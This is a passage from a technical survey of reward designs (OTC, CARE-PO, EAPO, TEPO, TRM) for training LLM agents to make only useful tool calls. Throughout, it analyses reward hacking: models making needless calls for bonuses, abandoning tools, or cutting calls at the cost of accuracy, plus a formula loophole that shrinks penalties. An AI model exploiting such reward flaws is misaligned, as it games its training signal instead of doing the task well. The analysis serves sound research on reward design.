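The case shows that a released model can carry a tool habit that training rewarded by mistake, but a step bonus isn't known to have caused it. It isn't publicly known whether the reward counted calls or how large it was. A bonus for any use of the browser could produce this behaviour, and so could a grader that preferred answers that appeared to be based on a search.

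## Charging for useless calls or paying for useful ones

Withdrawing the bonus may not be enough to stop an agent from making too many calls, because a reward based only on outcomes doesn't discourage unnecessary calls that do no harm. The trainer can then penalize calls or reward only the ones that help. The simplest penalty is a fixed deduction per call. Zeng and colleagues cut calls by two thirds this way with little loss of accuracy, but Srinivasan's agent stopped calling its tools altogether once the deduction was large enough. More elaborate rewards try to remove wasted calls without discouraging useful ones.

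### Charging by the number of calls

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More!*, multiply the reward for a right answer by a factor that shrinks as calls increase. In the PPO version of their method, OTC, an attempt with $n$ calls earns

$$R = A\,\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi n}{2n + L}\right)$$

where $A$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $L$ is the most calls the agent may make. In the search experiments $L$ was 4, so a right answer earned 1 without any calls, 0.87 after one, 0.71 after two and 0.50 after four.

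The GRPO version compares each attempt with $n_{\min}$, the fewest calls that have so far produced a right answer to the same question. If $n_{\min}$ is zero, the formula above applies. Otherwise the reward is

$$R = A\,\sin\!\left(\frac{\pi n}{n + n_{\min}}\right)$$

If two calls are the fewest that have worked, a right answer earns 1 after two calls, 0.87 after four and 0.59 after eight.

Wang and colleagues first tried adding the call factor to the outcome reward, but the model scored higher by making fewer calls without getting the answer right. With $L$ at 4, a wrong answer without calls would earn 1 and a right answer after four calls would earn 1.5, so four calls would increase the expected reward only if they raised the chance of success by more than 50 percentage points. Multiplying the outcome reward by the call factor removes this incentive because a wrong answer earns nothing.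 When every attempt in a group fails, a fixed deduction per call would favour the attempt with the fewest calls, whereas OTC gives them all zero and GRPO makes no update.

However, OTC can still favour a less accurate strategy. When $L$ is 4, making four calls is worthwhile only if it at least doubles the chance of a right answer. If a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time from memory and 100% of the time after four searches, the reward favours answering from memory.

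Wang and colleagues compared OTC with Search-R1's plain outcome reward. The table gives percent accuracy and searches per question, without and with OTC, on Natural Questions, where most questions need one fact, and HotpotQA, where they need several.

| Model and method | Natural Questions, accuracy | Searches | HotpotQA, accuracy | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, PPO | 40.3 → 35.5 | 1.74 → 1.01 | 27.9 → 26.0 | 1.72 → 1.03 |
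| 3 billion parameters, GRPO | 40.4 → 44.4 | 1.43 → 1.01 | 31.2 → 36.5 | 1.80 → 1.39 |
| 7 billion parameters, PPO | 44.9 → 44.6 | 3.28 → 1.04 | 38.0 → 38.3 | 3.74 → 1.46 |
| 7 billion parameters, GRPO | 39.9 → 44.4 | 1.70 → 0.99 | 34.1 → 36.6 | 2.11 → 1.01 |

The largest saving, 68%, came from a model that had been making more than three searches per question on questions that mostly need one. Accuracy held or improved in three of the four pairs, but the smaller PPO model lost 4.8 points on Natural Questions. Even where overall accuracy was steady, the set of questions answered correctly changed. On Natural Questions, the larger PPO model answered 6.5% of the questions correctly that Search-R1 got wrong, and missed 6.9% that Search-R1 got right.

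Part of the drop in tool calls may come from the prompt, since Wang and colleagues also told the search models to call the tool only when necessary. They left the prompt unchanged in their maths experiments, and a seven-billion-parameter model's calls to a code interpreter still fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per problem on AIME 2024, while accuracy stayed at 36.7%. On AIME 2025, calls fell from 2.1 to 0.8 and the model solved one fewer of the 30 problems.

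### When the model stops calling

A larger model trained with OTC reduced its tool calls much further, to almost none. *CARE-PO* used its own implementation of OTC as a baseline and trained Qwen3.5 models of three sizes with it. After 300 training steps, the 27-billion-parameter model averaged 0.01 calls per attempt. A longer run of 1,000 steps also ended without calls, and the model's success rate on the training tasks fell as its calls did.

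The four- and nine-billion-parameter models didn't collapse, but size may not be the reason, because the largest model also trained at a learning rate two thirds higher. In Wang and colleagues' own GRPO runs, which used smaller models, OTC delayed training collapse.

OTC's formula can lead an agent to stop calling tools altogether. The fewest calls that have produced a right answer to a question, $n_{\min}$, can only go down, so one right answer without calls, even a lucky guess, sets it to zero for that question. From then on, every call reduces the reward for a right answer. Once all the attempts in a group answer without calls, GRPO has no attempt with calls to compare them against, so it can't reinforce a call that would have helped.

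CARE-PO instead fixes a budget for each task before training. A judge model takes an attempt that succeeded, reduces it to its essential steps, and uses the number of steps as the budget $B$. It also lists the facts that those steps had to find. The reward is

$$R = \big[A + (1-A)\,b\,K\big]\Big[1 + \tfrac12\tanh\big(\gamma(1-u)\big)\Big], \qquad u = \frac{S}{B} + (1 - K)$$

$K$ is the share of the listed facts that appeared in the agent's tool results, and $S$ is the number of calls, with exact repeats counted twice. A wrong answer earns at most $b$ in partial credit before multiplying by the second factor, and $\gamma$ sets how steeply the reward falls with each call.

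With a budget of four calls, $\gamma$ at 1 and all the facts found, a right answer earns 1.23 after two calls, 1.00 after four and 0.62 after eight. An agent that answers correctly without making any calls has found none of the facts, so $u$ is 1 and it earns 1.00. A lucky guess therefore earns no more than a right answer after four useful calls, and it doesn't change the budget for later attempts.

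The second safeguard adds the original successful attempt to each group as a ninth member. If this attempt's advantage is negative, the training code sets the advantage to zero, so training never pushes the model away from the attempt. Even if the model's own eight attempts make no calls, the group still contains one that does.

None of the CARE-PO models stopped calling tools. In the last fifth of training, fewer than 3% of attempts made no calls at any model size. The prompt can ask for low or high effort, and the penalty per call is higher at low effort. On GAIA, the long tool-use tasks mentioned earlier, the 27-billion-parameter model succeeded on 57.4% of questions with 5.2 calls per question at low effort, up from 51.3% with 10.7 calls before training. More than half of the nine-billion-parameter model's reduction in calls came from attempts that had previously reached the 20-call limit,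 nearly all of which were wrong.

The budget can still remove calls the model needs. Of the calls that the nine-billion-parameter model dropped at low effort, the judge classed 21% as necessary. On 2WikiMultihopQA, where most questions need only two facts, that model's success rate fell from 75.8% to 63.2%.

It is also unclear which safeguard prevented the collapse. The researchers didn't test the reward without the added attempt. They tested it without the charge for missing facts only at nine billion parameters, a size at which OTC hadn't collapsed either. Calls rose slightly in that test.

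### Charging less on hard questions

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, argue that a strong penalty for tool calls early in training discourages a model from exploring its tools, so it learns to avoid them before learning when they help. They don't test this claim against OTC. But it fits the earlier runs in which models abandoned tools they used badly, since a penalty would make using those tools even less rewarding.

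Their method, EAPO, makes sixteen attempts at each question and disables the tools in at least two of them. The share of the sixteen that fail, $d$, measures how hard the question is for the model at that point. The reward is then

$$R' = \big[d + (1-d)\,e^{-\beta(n - n_{\min})}\big]\,R$$

where $R$ is the original reward, $n_{\min}$ is the fewest calls among the right answers in the group, and $\beta$ was 1 in the main experiments. Attempts without calls pay no charge. If only one attempt in sixteen is right, one call more than the minimum reduces that attempt's reward by 4%. If half are right, the reduction is 32%, and if fifteen are right, it is 59%. The charge therefore rises as the model learns, without a fixed schedule.

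EAPO ensures that each group includes some attempts without tools, which show whether the model can answer unaided, as AKBE's attempts without search do. EAPO's tool-free attempts complement CARE-PO's added attempt, which ensures that each group has at least one with tools.

With Qwen2.5-7B on four sets of multi-fact questions, EAPO averaged 2.08 calls per question, compared with 2.87 for GRPO. F1, which here measures word overlap between the answer and the reference, rose from 46.8 to 51.6. On maths, accuracy rose from 60.2% to 63.5%, but both methods made about one call per problem, so EAPO made fewer calls only on search.

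Some of the gain comes from a separate change that gives more weight to tokens in correct answers that the model was unsure of. When Chen and colleagues removed that change, F1 on HotpotQA fell from 54.1 to 51.4. When they removed the tool-call penalty instead, F1 fell to 51.2 and calls rose from 1.99 to 3.49. They didn't report a run that kept the penalty but dropped the tool-free attempts, so how much those attempts contribute is unknown.

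A larger $\beta$ lowered accuracy, though it made little difference in the first 25 steps or so, when most attempts were wrong. The formula is also flawed because the factor shrinks penalties as well as rewards. A badly formatted attempt has an original reward of −1, but if half the group is right and the attempt makes two calls more than the minimum, it loses only 0.57. The paper doesn't report a model exploiting this. A trainer could avoid the problem by applying the factor only to positive rewards.

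### Charging only the excess

If each training task comes with a reference solution, the trainer can leave a reasonable number of calls free and charge only for those beyond it. Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesize and Reward*, did this for agents that operate simulated services such as banking and calendars. Most of their reward depends on whether the calls run and what share of the reference steps they cover, and coverage encourages extra calls in the same way as ASTRA's recall. To counter this, they added the term

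$$R_{\text{excess}} = -\alpha\,\frac{\max(0,\; n - B)}{B}, \qquad B = g + \lceil \beta g \rceil$$

where $g$ is the number of calls in the reference solution. With $\beta$ at 0.5, a four-call solution gives a budget of six. The total reward includes this term at a weight of 0.15, and $\alpha$ is 0.5, so the seventh call costs 0.0125. Covering one more of four reference steps adds 0.125. On these two terms alone, an extra call is worth making if it has a 10% chance of completing a missing step.

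The penalty is therefore mild, and it doesn't apply to calls within the budget. An agent that knows the four-call solution can add two useless calls without being penalized. The penalty also depends on the reference solution, which comes from a teacher model's attempt and may not be the shortest.

Abdelaziz and colleagues retrained a four-billion-parameter model with parts of the reward removed and tested it on multi-turn function calling, simulated customer service and a general test of tool-use skills:

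| Reward | Function calling | Customer service | Tool-use skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 29.0 | 28.6 | 78.2 |
| No charge for excess calls | 25.0 | 28.5 | 76.5 |
| Charge for every call beyond the reference ($\beta = 0$) | 22.4 | 25.5 | 78.6 |

According to the paper's summary, removing the penalty lowers the total score across the three tests by about 9 points. But in the table, that loss belongs to the last row, which keeps the penalty and removes the two spare calls. Removing the penalty lowers the total by just under 6 points, mostly in function calling. A strict budget did worse than no penalty on two of the three tests, which suggests that the spare calls matter more than the penalty.

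The differences may partly be noise. When Abdelaziz and colleagues regenerated the training data with another teacher model, the function-calling score of the same four-billion-parameter model fell from 29.0 to 22.6. That drop is about as large as the biggest change in the table, and they describe the comparison's results as within noise.

### Paying for calls that reduce uncertainty

A trainer can also reward a call for what it achieves. In *Rethinking the Role of Entropy in Optimizing Tool-Use Behaviors*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measure this by the change in the model's uncertainty. They average the entropy of its next-token predictions over the reasoning before a call and again over the reasoning after it. If the average falls, the call counts as useful.

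To check the idea, they used GPT-4o-mini to judge individual calls as good or poor. In Qwen3-8B, entropy fell by an average of 0.025 after good calls and rose by 0.019 after poor ones. The pattern was weaker in Llama 3.1 on search questions, where entropy rose slightly even after good calls.

Their method, TEPO, has two versions. The first multiplies the answer's score $F$ by the share of calls that reduced entropy:

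$$R = F\,\frac{k}{n}$$

where $k$ is the number of such calls. An attempt without calls keeps the whole of $F$, so this version is really a charge on calls that leave the model no more certain. The second version gives each call its own reward,

$$R_j = F\,(1 + \alpha I_j)$$

where $I_j$ is 1 if call $j$ reduced entropy and 0 otherwise. Training applies this reward to the reasoning just before the call, so two calls in one attempt can receive different advantages, which ordinary GRPO doesn't allow.

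On maths and multi-fact questions with Qwen2.5-7B, the first version made 1.64 calls per question and averaged a score of 37.8, while GRPO made 1.97 calls and averaged 38.9. The second version averaged 42.4 but made 3.99 calls, almost as many as the model made before reinforcement learning. Its reward was therefore large enough to prevent the fall in calls that GRPO produced.

The 3.5-point gain comes entirely from the two editions of AIME, which together have 60 problems. Averaged over the three sets of multi-fact questions, the second version and GRPO both scored 50.4. On three harder search benchmarks, where Li and colleagues used Qwen3-8B, the second version made 1.84 calls and scored 9.9, while GRPO made 1.77 calls and scored 9.4.

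The uncertainty measure also became less reliable with training. Once the model was trained with the first version, entropy on the harder search benchmarks fell by 0.041 after poor calls, more than it had fallen after good calls before training (0.025). The model seems to have become more certain after any call, so a reward for falling entropy would also reward poor calls. The second version weakened the measure less, as entropy fell by only 0.010 after poor calls. The judge rated 18.5% of the calls made by the model trained with this version as good, up from 14% before training, so most were still poor.

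### Paying a model that scores each call

A separate model can score the calls instead. In *Empowering LLM Tool Invocation with Tool-call Reward Model*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-R1 attempt search questions and then label each of its calls. A call got 1 if it made real progress on the task and had sensible parameters, and 0 otherwise. They trained a three-billion-parameter model, TRM, on 10,000 labelled attempts to predict these labels, and used its scores as rewards for another model's calls.

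Simply adding such scores to GRPO led the model to make fewer calls rather than better ones. The researchers trace this to normalising the scores across the whole group. Suppose four attempts each make a first call that scores 0.9, and two of them make a second call, scoring 0.4 and 0.6. The mean of the six scores is 0.77, so both second calls get a negative reward, which an attempt can avoid by stopping after one call. The model can therefore learn to stop early even though the scores themselves are never negative.

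They therefore normalise each turn separately. The two second calls are now compared with their own mean of 0.5, so the better one gets a positive reward and the worse one a negative reward. The weight, which is 0.01 in GRPO, is applied after normalisation and so keeps its effect. If only one attempt reaches a given turn, there is no other call to compare it with, so its call gets no useful signal.

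TRM's PPO version adds the raw scores to the reward at a weight of 0.05. Each call can only increase the total, the same problem Gao and colleagues found when they summed the scores of reasoning steps. With at most five searches per question, the weighted sum can't exceed 0.25, while a right answer earns 1.

Ma and colleagues report the following average accuracy over seven sets of questions, without and with TRM:

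| Model | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.8 → 34.9 | 42.3 → 43.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.9 → 40.0 | 46.9 → 48.6 |

The gains are consistent but small, between 1.2 and 2.2 points. TRM's labels also use a looser definition of necessity than the judge in *Spurious Tool Use* does. TRM may reward a search for a fact the model could produce without searching, because the search can still make progress on the task.

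### One task under each reward

Suppose a task has a four-call reference solution, and the agent answers correctly 65% of the time after two calls and 80% after either four or eight. A right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. The table gives the expected reward when a bonus or a charge is 0.1 per call, and when the excess charge uses the formula above with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ at 0.5. For OTC and EAPO, the fewest calls that have produced a right answer is two, and for EAPO, 75% of the group is right.

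| Reward | Two calls | Four calls | Eight calls | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.80 | Four or eight |
| Bonus per call | 0.85 | 1.20 | 1.60 | Eight |
| Charge per call | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.00 | Two |
| Charge beyond a budget of six | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.63 | Four |
| OTC | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.47 | Four |
| EAPO | 0.65 | 0.28 | 0.20 | Two |

The bonus favours eight calls even though the last four are useless. If the trainer capped the bonus at four calls, four and eight calls would tie at a reward of 1.20. The charge per call favours two calls, although accuracy is 15 points lower than with four. A charge below 0.075 per call would favour four, but to find that figure the trainer has to know how much the extra calls help, which differs from task to task.

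Under the budget, four calls earn 0.80, which is more than two or eight calls earn, although six would earn the same. At the budget's published weight of 0.15, the penalty for eight calls is only 0.025, and four calls still earn more.

EAPO leads to the same result as the plain charge here because its exponential factor is steep. At 75% accuracy, two calls beyond the minimum reduce the reward for a right answer by 65%. On a question where only one attempt in sixteen is right, they would reduce it by about 5%. EAPO therefore penalizes extra calls only lightly on questions the model usually fails, but on questions it usually answers correctly, EAPO can discourage calls that still improve accuracy.

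### What each method needs

A step bonus needs only a counter. The other rewards need more information about the task or about the calls:

| Method | What it needs beyond the outcome reward and a count of calls |
|---|---|
| OTC | A record of the fewest calls that have answered each question correctly |
| EAPO | Several attempts per question, some with the tools disabled |
| Excess charge | A reference solution for each task, with its number of calls |
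| CARE-PO | A successful attempt at each task, and a judge model before and during training |
| TEPO | The model's next-token probabilities before and after every call |
| TRM | 10,000 labelled attempts and a second model to score every call |

OTC and EAPO are the easiest to add because they use attempts that GRPO already makes and, like FrameThinker's consistency check, need no judge. But their estimate of how many calls a question needs comes from the model being trained, so it can be wrong in the same way as the model.

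Reference solutions and judged budgets stay fixed as the model changes, but they limit which tasks can be used for training. ASTRA's F1 reward needs sub-tasks with known answers, and the penalty for excess calls needs an environment where a teacher's solution can be rerun. CARE-PO started from about 64,000 successful attempts and kept 1,825 after its checks, partly because a task needs enough surplus calls for some to be removed. It trained on 300 of those and was limited to tasks that a program can grade.
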